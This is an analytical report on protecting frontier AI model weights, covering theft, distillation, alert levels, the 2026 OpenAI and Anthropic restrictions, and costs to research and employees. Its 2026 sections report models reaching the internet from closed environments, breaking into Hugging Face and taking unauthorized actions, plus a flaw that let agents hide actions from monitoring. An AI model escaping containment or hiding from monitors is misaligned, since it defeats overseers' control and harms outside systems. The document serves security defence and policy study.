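Restrictions on customers are more useful here. A company can check who its customers are, limit how much each can ask, and look for groups of accounts asking similar questions. It can also keep its best model for internal use only, as the draft SL5 standard assumes. Outsiders then have no answers to copy, but the company gives up the income from selling access.

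Distillation gives a rival less reason to attempt a difficult theft, so strict isolation is most valuable for models the public can't use and for abilities that are hard to copy from a model's answers.

### What is known of outright weight theft

Reuters wrote in early October 2026 that few cases are known in which malicious actors stole model weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation (Alper, in French translation *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*).

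Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent letters dated 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to the companies' weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing the weights of one advanced model, and that theft by a hostile group could endanger humanity.

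Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Reuters, and no company's reply to Khanna appears to be public. Khanna is in the House minority, so he can't compel answers on his own.

### Why a thin public record proves little

The lack of known thefts could mean that the defences work, that thieves have found easier ways to get what they want, or that thefts have happened without becoming public. The weight each explanation deserves depends on how likely a theft is to become public.

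Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a state has secretly stolen a leading model's weights. If *q* is the probability that such a theft would have become public by now, then after hearing of none, they should lower that chance to

0.3(1 − *q*) / (0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.7)

The chance falls to about 4% if *q* is 90%, but only to about 28% if *q* is 10%, in which case they have learned almost nothing from the lack of reports. The 30% is only an example, but whatever the starting figure, a lack of reports is informative only if thefts usually come to light.

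There are good reasons to think *q* is low for theft by a state. The thief copies the file, so the owner doesn't find it missing. The LLaMA leak was revealed when someone posted the model, but a state that wants to use a model in secret has no reason to publish it. Spies have also controlled government networks for years without being discovered, and those governments presumably cared about security at least as much as a young AI company does.

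A company that detects a theft may keep quiet, because announcing it could embarrass the company, help other attackers or interfere with an investigation. Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning very large stock market flotations, which gives them another reason to avoid bad news. OpenAI knew about its 2023 break-in long before the public did.

The known cases probably also make the routes that are easy to see look more common than they are. Distillation leaves records in the victim's customer logs, and victims have a commercial interest in publicising it. Criminal cases against employees become public in court. A quiet copy over the network or a bribed technician may leave no public trace.

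None of this is evidence that secret thefts have happened. Weights may be hard to steal, and until recently many thieves may have been satisfied with research ideas or with the good models that developers give away. A state might also have decided that distillation was cheaper and less risky.

Full answers to Khanna's letters would help, but on its own, an answer of "no known attempts" would mean only that the company hadn't noticed any. Information about its records would be more useful. If the company meters every connection out of the machines that hold its weights and keeps the readings, it may be able to show that too little data left in a given year to make up even a compressed copy. That would rule out a complete theft over those connections in that year, provided nobody tampered with the meters.

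## Tightening access when the threat rises

A company could keep moderate limits on access to its model weights in ordinary times and tighten those limits when a theft looks more likely. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, nearly all of the benefit of model weights comes from using them online, because customers have to reach them and researchers have to train them. A temporary air gap would give up much of that benefit for a few weeks rather than permanently.

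In normal operation, an AI company might cap outbound data from the weight enclave, allow connections only to approved destinations, and let perhaps a hundred people run code on the weights. At the first warning, it would remove every nonessential destination from the list, lower the cap, stop remote logins and suspend access for anyone whose work can wait. If the threat grew, it would keep only the connection that carries answers to customers. As a last step, it would disconnect the machines, and customers would have to use an older model.

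A warning could be a tip from an intelligence agency, signs of an intruder, or news of a flaw in equipment the company uses. The threat can also rise when the company is about to finish a model that is much more worth stealing.

### Graded alerts in the US military

The US military has used alert levels for its computer networks since the late 1990s. The original scheme, INFOCON, had five levels, with level 5 for normal operation. At level 4, commanders could limit web browsing to government sites. At level 3 they disconnected unclassified dial-up lines, at level 2 they could take non-essential networks offline, and at level 1 they isolated compromised machines.

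In 2006 US Strategic Command rebuilt the scheme around readiness, so that it also allowed for intruders nobody had noticed instead of only reacting to signs of an attack. At higher levels, administrators compared their systems more often with a known good copy and restored anything that had changed.

The military has since replaced INFOCON with Cyberspace Protection Conditions, which rank the work that the networks support. The two calmest levels give priority to all functions, and the most severe gives it only to critical ones. An AI company would need a similar ranking before an emergency, because its researchers are unlikely to agree during one on whose experiments are critical. But there are no public figures on how many intrusions a raised alert level has prevented, so the military's experience is more useful as a guide to organising such a scheme than as evidence that it works.

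### The order to disconnect Ivanti devices

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to respond to an urgent cyber threat, and in early 2024 it ordered them to disconnect widely used devices sold by Ivanti, an American software company. The devices let employees connect to their office network remotely. On 10 January, Ivanti disclosed two flaws in them that attackers were already exploiting. The security company Volexity traced the attacks back to at least 3 December 2023.

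CISA tightened its demands in two steps. On 19 January it told agencies to install Ivanti's temporary fix by 22 January and to remove any device that showed signs of a break-in. Attackers then found ways around the fix. On 31 January CISA ordered agencies to disconnect all the affected devices by the end of 2 February. Before reconnecting a device, an agency had to reset it to factory settings, install patched software, and replace the keys, certificates and passwords stored on it. Agencies also had to assume that attackers had taken over the accounts linked to the devices, and reset those accounts by 1 March.

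Agencies had to report back to CISA within days, but no agency-by-agency record of compliance appears to be public. CISA's own systems were breached between 23 and 26 January, when an intruder used an Ivanti device to reach a system holding information about the security of chemical plants. The intrusion came after the deadline for the temporary fix and a week before the deadline for disconnection. CISA took the system offline and said it had found no evidence that anyone had removed data.

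On 29 February, CISA and its partners warned, based partly on CISA's laboratory tests, that an intruder might be able to keep control of a device even after a factory reset. Ivanti replied that it knew of no case where this had worked on a customer's device.

The order removed a dangerous entry point within two days, much faster than agencies usually replace equipment. But 61 days passed between the first known attack and the deadline for disconnection. If the devices had led to model weights, the amount a thief could have taken would have depended on the limits already in place. The looser cap from the earlier calculations, 2.7 gigabytes a day, would have let out about 165 gigabytes in that time. This is less than a fifth of a 1-terabyte model, but more than twice the size of the same model after a thief has compressed it sixteenfold. Under the stricter cap of 170 megabytes a day, the thief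 could have taken about 10 gigabytes, a sixth of the compressed model.

### What a temporary restriction can achieve

Intruders usually control their software from outside, so cutting the connection should leave it without instructions. GoldenJackal, for example, could send new commands only by USB drive. But about half of the toolkits that ESET studied worked without new commands, so an attacker who expects isolation can write software that needs none. Such software handles unexpected changes badly, and a company could introduce some by moving the weights or changing how it stores them.

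Intruders who are disconnected also learn that they have been detected. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch for a while, to learn how the attackers got in and which other machines they control. Watching is riskier when the target is model weights, because the company can't get them back once they are stolen. As a compromise, the company could lower the cap on outbound data to a very slow rate, which may look like an ordinary fault while the investigators work.

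Supporters also argue that fewer connections give attackers less to attack. How much this helps depends on how secure the remaining connections are. Suppose each connection independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use. The chance that at least one connection has such a flaw is 64% with 20 connections (1 − 0.95^20) but 23% with five. If each connection instead has a 90% chance of a usable flaw, the attacker will almost certainly find a way in with either number, so cutting to five barely helps. The company then has to repair the remaining connections or remove them all.

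The argument about cost depends on the company being able to tell when the threat is low. Suppose it applies its strictest rules for 10% of the year. If its warnings are no better than chance, those rules will be in force during about 10% of attempted thefts, so the company gets about a tenth of the protection of year-round strict rules for roughly a tenth of the cost. If the warnings are good enough for the strict periods to cover half of the attempts, it gets about half of the protection for the same cost. RAND estimates that each leading state can run more than 100 serious operations a year, which is a reason to doubt that an AI company has many quiet weeks.

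Even well-timed restrictions do little against a slow theft. If a theft would take 200 days under the permanent cap, disconnecting the machines for 20 of those days extends it to 220 days, unless the company uses the break to find the intruder. The military's 2006 change makes sense because checking and rebuilding machines can remove an intruder whom a pause in traffic would only delay.

### Late warnings and lost services

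The Ivanti attackers had been inside some networks for weeks before anyone issued a warning. Similarly, the US military banned USB drives in November 2008 only after finding that a worm had spread through them into classified networks. Cleanup took more than a year, and the military began to relax the temporary ban only in February 2010, about 15 months after imposing it.

A warning can also come minutes too late. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, a 1-terabyte model can leave in about 13 minutes, before most security teams could meet to discuss an alarm. Temporary restrictions can therefore supplement a permanent cap on transfer speed but not replace it. With a cap of 250 kilobits a second, a security team that takes two and a half hours to react loses at most about 280 megabytes.

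Tightening access can still help once an intruder is inside. A thief who has half of the weights still needs much of the rest, and removing unneeded staff accounts may take away the one the thief is using. The objection is strongest against a plan that consists only of disconnection, and weaker if the company also looks for intruders and replaces its keys.

The remaining objection is that isolated machines still need services from outside. Software needs patches, and the weeks after a warning are a bad time to go without them. Security staff need logs to see what is happening, and a server may have to check passwords against another system. A company that disconnects its machines without preparing can leave them outdated, unmonitored, and inaccessible to its own administrators.

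Each of these services has a substitute. Staff can bring in patches on checked disks or through a one-way link into the enclave. The company can run a separate login system inside the enclave and either store logs there or send them out over a capped connection. At 16 kilobits a second, that connection could carry 170 megabytes of logs a day, which would help investigators but be too slow for most thieves to steal the weights. But someone has to build and test the substitutes beforehand. Without them, a company will probably keep the old connections open during an alert, as OpenAI did in 2026.

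### OpenAI's restrictions from July to October 2026

OpenAI tightened restrictions on its research network several times in these months to contain its own models rather than to prevent theft. Models had reached the internet from environments that were meant to be closed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the earliest restriction, which was small. The company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI restored limited access once it had built new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and given users more control.

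A much broader restriction followed that month, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again through a narrower, safer path. It then reviewed the paused workloads one at a time, letting some resume under the new controls and holding others back for changes.

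The next trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model then in development, had critical cyber capabilities, the level at which its safety rules require the strongest safeguards. OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). From then on, it applied the strictest controls to all work on Astra and all other cyber-related workloads.

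On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and safety and alignment research was first in line. OpenAI thus ranked its work much as the military scheme does, though it seems to have done so during the emergency.

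By September OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. It gave them a stored copy of web pages on which they could practise searching and browsing. It also cut the number of outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard.

After a further incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the problem in less than 15 minutes and a person soon began to review it. The automatic stop didn't work as intended, however, and someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause any run that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was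 a false alarm. If this alert had top priority, the response took several times longer than the rule allowed, even though the company had spent two months preparing for such an event.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents search for ways out of its research systems. Internal testing found weaknesses in most of the remaining connections. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said none of the routes was easy to exploit while evading its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident.

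These findings favour the pessimistic version of the calculation about connections. Reducing the number of connections wasn't enough, because the ones kept open for good reasons were also weak. A thief inside the network could have looked for the same flaws, but OpenAI's agents worked with its code and configuration details, which an outside attacker would first have to steal.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it would keep training its most advanced models without live internet access, and would do the same for most evaluations, making an emergency measure its normal practice. The company said the internet wasn't necessary for this work, which suggests that some of the connections it cut in the summer had been there mainly for convenience. An alert can be useful even if no attack follows, because it forces a company to find out which connections it needs.

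OpenAI's research clusters still have some connections to outside networks, which the company needs to run and monitor its experiments. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. In October they said they hadn't verified the repairs to those vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

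The measures protect against only some kinds of theft. Training clusters hold weights, so removing their routes to the internet should make it harder for a thief to upload the files. But OpenAI's announcements concern research systems, while other copies of the weights serve customers. A cached copy of the web also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk. Futurism, citing the *Financial Times*, had earlier described other restrictions that address the threat from employees, which reduced the number who could see sensitive information and limited where they could discuss it.

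### Anthropic's pauses and the return to normal

Anthropic took comparable steps after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Reuters reported that the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks", resuming them by 31 August, and briefly halted its own. It also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

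Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three of the incidents to a misconfigured environment run by an outside evaluator. A plan for tightening access therefore has to include contractors. If a company has lent unreleased weights to a partner, disconnecting its own machines would leave the partner's copy online.

On 9 October Anthropic extended its restrictions on live internet access to all its internal evaluations. It moved some public tests offline and dropped others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

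Neither company has published a measurable condition for lifting its current limits. Anthropic will keep them until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. OpenAI is waiting for improvements that "justify broader internet access" but hasn't explained what those would be, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out. CISA's order was clearer because it specified exactly what an agency had to do before reconnecting a device. Vague conditions let a company lift limits early under commercial pressure, or keep burdensome ones long after they are needed.

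### Why the strictest level needs years of preparation

OpenAI could change its network within weeks because it was rearranging systems it already had. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to make a much larger change within six months, moving to the air-gapped network described in its draft standard.

The Task Force describes this aim as preserving an option. A company that adopted SL5 today would slow its research while competitors carried on, possibly years before its models were worth a top-priority operation by a state. But a company that waits until the danger is obvious may be unable to get the buildings or chips in time. The plan is to do the slow work early and put off the restrictions that hamper daily research.

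Six months is far too long for a response to a break-in, so a company would have to base its decision on a forecast. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company approaching fully automated AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. A company can track its progress towards that point more easily than it can predict a spy agency's next operation, though a sudden jump in AI ability could still leave it with less than six months.

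Buildings are the most obvious obstacle, because few ordinary offices or rented data halls could meet the draft's rules for a red zone after a quick refit. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and every pipe and duct has to pass through it without weakening it. The zone has soundproofing and normally no windows. Builders should include shielding against stray radio signals during construction as far as possible. The site needs room for outer fences and controlled areas, and guards may have to respond to an alarm within five minutes.

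Researchers need such rooms too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would mean placing research teams inside them, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world", according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026). He doubted that the security benefit would justify the burden on a company acting alone. With the shielded city offices in the draft standard, researchers would not have to move to the data centres, but the company would have to build the offices before the emergency.

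Chips take even longer, because an AI company has to specify their security features in its contracts years before it knows whether it will need SL5. When the chips arrive, the company should test a sample to confirm, for example, that they reject unsigned code and keep the main processor out of their memory. If a feature is missing, software can't add it after the chips are installed.

A company can hire quickly, but vetting new staff takes longer. Under the draft, every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and for the two highest levels investigators also interview the candidate and referees. People at the top level go through screening again every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Mass hiring during an emergency would also give a foreign intelligence service a good opportunity to place an agent.

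Two authorised people must always be present in a red zone. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than eight full-time employees, or about ten allowing for holidays and illness. A company with five such zones would need about 50, plus anyone needed to escort visitors. New staff can have provisional access while their vetting continues, but only with extra controls that take up the time of people who already have clearance.

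That leaves the six months for moving the work, including transferring weights into the enclaves, testing and signing the code that runs there, and teaching researchers to work without an internet connection. An OpenAI security engineer quoted by UNN said that thousands of researchers there constantly create, change and test training environments, so a plan written one year could be badly out of date the next. Nobody has shown that a large AI company can make the move in six months. Moving one real training run into a finished enclave each year would be a reasonable test, and would also show which outside services researchers had started relying on since the last test.

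## What isolation costs providers and researchers in money and time

Isolating model weights requires spending on buildings, equipment and staff. It also slows research, keeps some products off the market, and can shut out smaller companies and outside researchers. AI companies have published few figures on any of this. The most useful recent ones come from OpenAI, which changed its research network in 2026. It did so mainly to contain its own models, so its figures are only a rough guide to the cost of preventing theft.

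### Buildings, equipment and staff

No AI company appears to have published a price for an SL4 or SL5 facility, but government buildings give some sense of scale. Press reports say the NSA's data centre in Utah, a site of roughly 65 megawatts that opened around 2014, cost about $1.5 billion to build, or about $23 million per megawatt. That sum includes the power supply and cooling that any data centre needs, so it doesn't show how much the security added.

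Staff costs are easier to estimate. Keeping two authorised people in each of five red zones around the clock takes about 50 employees. If each costs $200,000 a year, this staffing costs $10 million a year, about 5% of the nearly $200 million that RAND cites as the cost of training Gemini Ultra.

Monitoring may raise computing costs. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the model runs it covers, though this varies a lot by type of work. If those runs take up half of a research cluster, the company needs about 10% more computing overall. The monitoring looks for models that misbehave, so a company worried only about theft might not need all of it.

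OpenAI also uses AI agents to attack its own defences. It has reserved "substantial compute" to do this continuously, according to the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the amount already used as vast, but neither description would help another company much in setting a budget.

Security work also takes engineers' time. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one unnamed person quoted by The Indian Express. If the figure is right, this was a large commitment, and the main loss was probably the product work those engineers put aside. It is unclear how long they stayed on security work.

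### Slower research

In the same August statement, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures for either.

For two weeks in the summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in September it stopped training its most advanced models for another 11 days. The pauses total 25 days, or about 7% of a year. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold, so the delay could be shorter than that. It could also be longer, because many experiments had to wait until engineers had moved them to the new systems.

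Some of the delay has continued since training resumed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new requirements slow model releases. But the requirements include safety reviews and stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended, which a company might want even without isolation.

Work that used to rely on the internet needs a substitute for it. Building OpenAI's stored copy of the web was mostly a one-off cost, but web pages go out of date, so someone has to keep refreshing the copy and checking what comes in.

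Isolation also makes software more work to install. A modern program may depend on hundreds of packages that outsiders write and update, and in an enclave with no outside connection, staff have to bring in, test and sign each one. A third-party package service saves a lot of this work. OpenAI, for example, runs some of its models' commands in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and used to let the models install certain software there through one such service, Artifactory.

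A research team that uses 300 packages, each with four new versions a year, would spend 1,200 hours a year checking them if each version took an hour. That is about two-thirds of one person's working time. Several teams can share the work, and the company can skip updates it doesn't need, but skipping updates leaves known flaws unrepaired for longer. An hour's check is also unlikely to find sabotage that a state has hidden carefully.

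No study appears to compare the productivity of air-gapped AI research with that of ordinary AI research. The nearest evidence comes from *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), in which the economist Daniel Gross examined a US programme that ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret during the Second World War. The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view, but they also restricted their commercial use and held back later inventions that might have built on them. An air gap around weights still lets colleagues discuss ideas, so Gross's findings apply more to compartmentation, which stops people from learning about each other's projects.

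### Training one model across several sites

A company may want to train a model in several data centres because no single site has enough electricity or chips. In the simplest arrangement, each site has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites average their proposed changes to the weights, which keeps the copies identical. Each site proposes one number for each weight, so its changes are about as large as the model. For a model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each, every site has to send 2 terabytes per step, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

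A cap that stops a thief from taking a 2-terabyte file also stops this exchange. At 2.7 gigabytes a day, a single training step would take two years. Exempting training traffic would defeat the cap's purpose, because a thief who had an early copy of the model and all the later changes could reconstruct the finished version.

The draft SL5 standard caps what a weight enclave can send over the network and requires disks for larger transfers, so it may rule out training across sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging disks daily, but sites would then train separately for much longer than researchers have usually tried. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of machines train separately for 500 steps at a time, and the result was as good as with an exchange after every step, though their models had at most 400 million parameters. If a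 step for a large model takes 20 seconds, a site would complete 4,320 steps between daily exchanges. The sites' copies of the model would have much more time to drift apart, and averaging them might produce a worse model.

Reinforcement learning may tolerate the delay better, since much of the work is generating practice answers, which sites can do separately. But a site that receives new weights once a day generates answers with a model up to a day old, which can make training less efficient.

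The company can avoid these problems by doing the whole run at one site. It then has to find all the electricity in one place, and may have to wait years for the power lines.

### Studying what happens inside a model

The draft standard keeps interpretability work inside the enclave. Researchers can't easily take their data elsewhere, because a record of a model's internal activity can be larger than the model.

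The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, and each layer passes on 16,384 numbers for every token. At 16 bits per number, that comes to about 4 megabytes per token, compared with a few bytes for the text. Recording these numbers for 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 2 terabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights.

The draft's ban on interactive coding also slows this work. Much interpretability research is exploratory, so a researcher looks at a result, changes a few lines of code and tries again, perhaps 20 times a day. If testing and signing each change takes two hours, she gets about four attempts in a working day.

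A company could sign a general tool once and let researchers change only its settings, such as which layer to examine. That would restore most of the speed for experiments the tool's designers had expected. But a tool flexible enough for original research might also reveal the weights a little at a time. Researchers can develop their methods on a less sensitive model, but the results may not carry over to the most capable one, which they usually have the strongest reasons to study.

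Hindering interpretability research can also reduce security. The SL5 draft lists a misaligned model among the possible insider threats, and interpretability is one way to detect one. An enclave that makes the weights harder to steal could therefore also make it harder to detect that the model itself is dangerous. Giving safety researchers priority for signing and computing time would reduce this problem without weakening the isolation.

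### Products that a company can't offer

A company that puts its best model behind an air gap can still sell access to a weaker one, so it loses only the difference between what customers would pay for the two. That difference may be large if competitors keep selling their best models, and small if they withhold theirs too.

A cap on outbound data sacrifices less revenue than full isolation, because the company can still sell text. Images, voice and video are harder to sell under a cap because their files are larger. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the picture generator on separate machines, but this works only if it is a separate model. Some models produce speech or pictures themselves, so the large output comes from the machines that hold the valuable weights.

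Instead, the model can send out a compact code that software outside the enclave turns into sound. Modern methods can carry understandable speech at about 6 kilobits a second. A cap of 250 kilobits a second would serve about 40 listeners at once instead of two, which is still far too few for a consumer product. Video needs much more data, so companies will probably have to offer it from models they are less afraid of losing.

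Isolation also limits where a company can offer its service. Providers place copies of a model in several countries to shorten delays and to serve customers who must keep their data in their own country. Each extra copy needs its own guarded facility. A company that keeps its weights in only two or three places may lose some of those customers, and it can't sell copies for customers to run on their own premises.

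A company that gets most of its money for chips from customers can't put its best model in an SL5 facility unless it finds other income or a weaker product that still sells. Thiergart and colleagues may be right that research inside the company will become the most valuable use of the best models, but the company has to pay for its chips in the meantime.

### Smaller companies

Many of the costs of isolation don't depend on the company's size. The 50 people needed to staff five red zones would be 1% of the workforce at a company with 5,000 employees, but half of it at a company with 100. A small company can make do with fewer zones, but even one needs about ten people.

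Chips are a further obstacle because manufacturers have much more reason to add security features for a customer who may buy hundreds of thousands of chips than for one who rents a few thousand from a cloud provider. RAND doubts that any standard cloud service could meet SL4, so renting is a poor alternative for now.

A specialist provider could lower the cost of isolation by building one set of red zones, vetting one team of guards and renting enclaves to several companies. But each company would have to trust the provider's staff, and one break-in could expose more than one company's weights.

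How much this exclusion matters depends on who has to follow the rules. If governments required SL5 only for models that a state would make a top-priority target, the requirement wouldn't affect most small companies. A broader rule could leave only the richest companies able to train advanced models.

### Outside researchers and evaluators

Academics rarely get access to the weights of closed models. They mostly query these models through the same interfaces as paying customers, or study models whose weights are public. Companies give some invited testers earlier access. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. For several months, they could try versions of the model at different stages of training, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

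Auditors need only an interface to question a model, but Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can examine a model's internals or retrain it can find weaknesses that questions alone would miss. They propose that auditors use restricted interfaces or work on the company's premises to reduce the risk of leaks.

Evaluators may also need to see the systems around a model. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, in their pilot review of OpenAI, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An evaluator with only a customer's account could hardly have found it.

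Isolation changes little for outsiders who test a model that the public can already use. Testing a model that a company keeps in an air-gapped network is much harder, because no remote interface exists. Outside testers would have to come to a red zone, where almost all of them would need a constant escort. If 100 testers each spent 40 hours there with a separate escort, the escorts would spend 4,000 hours in total, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. Nationality rules might exclude some testers altogether.

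A company could instead pass the testers' questions into the enclave and bring out the answers. This is cheaper, but the testers then have to trust the company to run the right model and report its answers honestly. Testers who work inside the enclave still need the company's approval to take anything out, so the company could suppress unwelcome findings. An agreement made before the tests could allow the company to remove only secrets and let an independent person settle disputes.

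Independent testing is especially valuable for models that never leave the company, because the public has no other way to learn what they can do. A company that adopts an air gap should therefore plan and pay for outside testers' access from the start. Adding it later would mean vetting people and building interfaces while the model is in use.

### Whether companies put speed before security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Five people with knowledge of OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to the report in The Indian Express. Some of those staff concluded that managers were more interested in keeping up with Google and Anthropic. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote an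 internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

OpenAI replies that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three people said it hadn't done before. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced plans for another "security sprint", in which researchers from Cathedral Systems will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defences. Cathedral is the start-up that said it had hacked into Anthropic a few days earlier.

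The two accounts partly describe different periods. Much of what the unnamed people describe happened before the changes of 2026. OpenAI refers to heavy investment but gives no figure. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence than either side's statements, because the company lost time in a close race by pausing. The pauses show that DePue's claim is too strong as a general rule.

But OpenAI paused after its models had broken into another company's systems and officials had started asking questions. A secret theft of weights would not create that pressure. DePue may therefore still be right about protection against spies, which a company can postpone without outsiders noticing.

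Companies fear losing researchers as well as slowing research. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of the openness of academic research, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion can lead to new ideas. Researchers who dislike working in windowless rooms without phones can move to a competitor and take their knowledge with them.

### How large the loss from a theft has to be

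Supporters of isolation argue that a theft would cost far more than preventing it. Whether this is true depends on the loss, *L*, and on the amount by which isolation lowers the yearly probability of a theft, Δ*p*. Isolation is worth its yearly cost, *C*, if

*C* < Δ*p* · *L*

The following table is an illustration. It gives the most that a company should spend each year for different values of *L* and Δ*p*.

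| Loss from a theft | Probability falls by 1 percentage point | By 5 points | By 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $500 million | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |

The smallest loss, about $200 million, is roughly RAND's figure for the cost of training Gemini Ultra. If isolation cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%, it would justify spending up to $10 million a year to prevent that loss. Staffing five red zones would use the entire $10 million, leaving nothing for buildings, chips or delays.

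Training cost is a poor measure of the loss, however, because the company still has its own copy of the model. It loses the advantage of being the only one with the model. If competitors would have caught up within six months anyway, the theft takes away at most six months of that advantage. The harm to everyone else could be much greater, for instance if the thief used the model for cyberattacks. A company that counts only its own loss of $10 billion would spend at most $500 million a year to lower the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points, even if a $1 trillion loss to the public justified spending a hundred times as much. This gap is the main economic argument for governments to require stronger protection or help pay for it.

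Nobody has measured Δ*p*, the reduction in the probability of theft, for any isolation measure. People who disagree about the value of isolation may therefore agree on its cost and disagree only about how likely theft is or how much an air gap would help.

A similar calculation works for time. Suppose isolation slows a company's research by 10%, or about 5.2 weeks a year, and a theft would wipe out its 13-week lead over the thief. If the company cares only about its lead over that rival, isolation is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least about 40 percentage points (5.2 ÷ 13). If the slowdown is only 1%, a reduction of 4 points is enough. If the thief is a year behind, a reduction of 10 points justifies a 10% slowdown.

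A company that slows its own work to protect its weights helps its domestic competitors, while a theft may mainly help a foreign state that is much further behind. Steven Adler, as quoted by UNN, objected specifically to a company air-gapping unilaterally. If all the leading companies accepted the same restrictions, none would fall behind the others, and the lost time would matter only against developers who hadn't joined.

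## What access restrictions cost in civil liberties

Vetting, monitoring and nationality rules require information about individual people, unlike a cap on outbound data, which treats everyone's traffic alike. Employees bear most of the resulting loss of civil liberties.

### Vetting and monitoring employees

The draft SL5 standard gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of the weights at level 5. People at each level must also follow the rules for the levels below it.

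| Level | What the employee accepts | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and notice of monitoring | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | The same form, with closer monitoring |
| 4 | Telling the company about travel; two-person authorisation | Interviews with the employee and referees as well |
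| 5 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, plus intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems |

Even level 1 staff go through the screening again every 18 months, only five months less often than the custodians.

Thiergart and colleagues call the disclosure form a "Private SF-86". The government's own SF-86 runs to more than 100 pages and covers relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and some kinds of mental health treatment. The private version would use only sources that a company may lawfully consult, but even level 1 staff, who can't access the weights, would have to complete it.

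Requiring background investigations of everyone is hard to justify, partly because the resulting files are worth stealing. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. A foreign intelligence service that stole similar files from an AI company would learn which engineers have debts or family abroad, so the company's own investigations would have made insiders easier to recruit.

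OpenAI has adopted some restrictions of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report of July 2025, describes biometric access controls (checks of physical features, such as fingerprints) and "information tenting", under which staff developing the o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The same article mentions reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has made employees hand over their passports, a far more serious restriction than anything in the SL5 draft.

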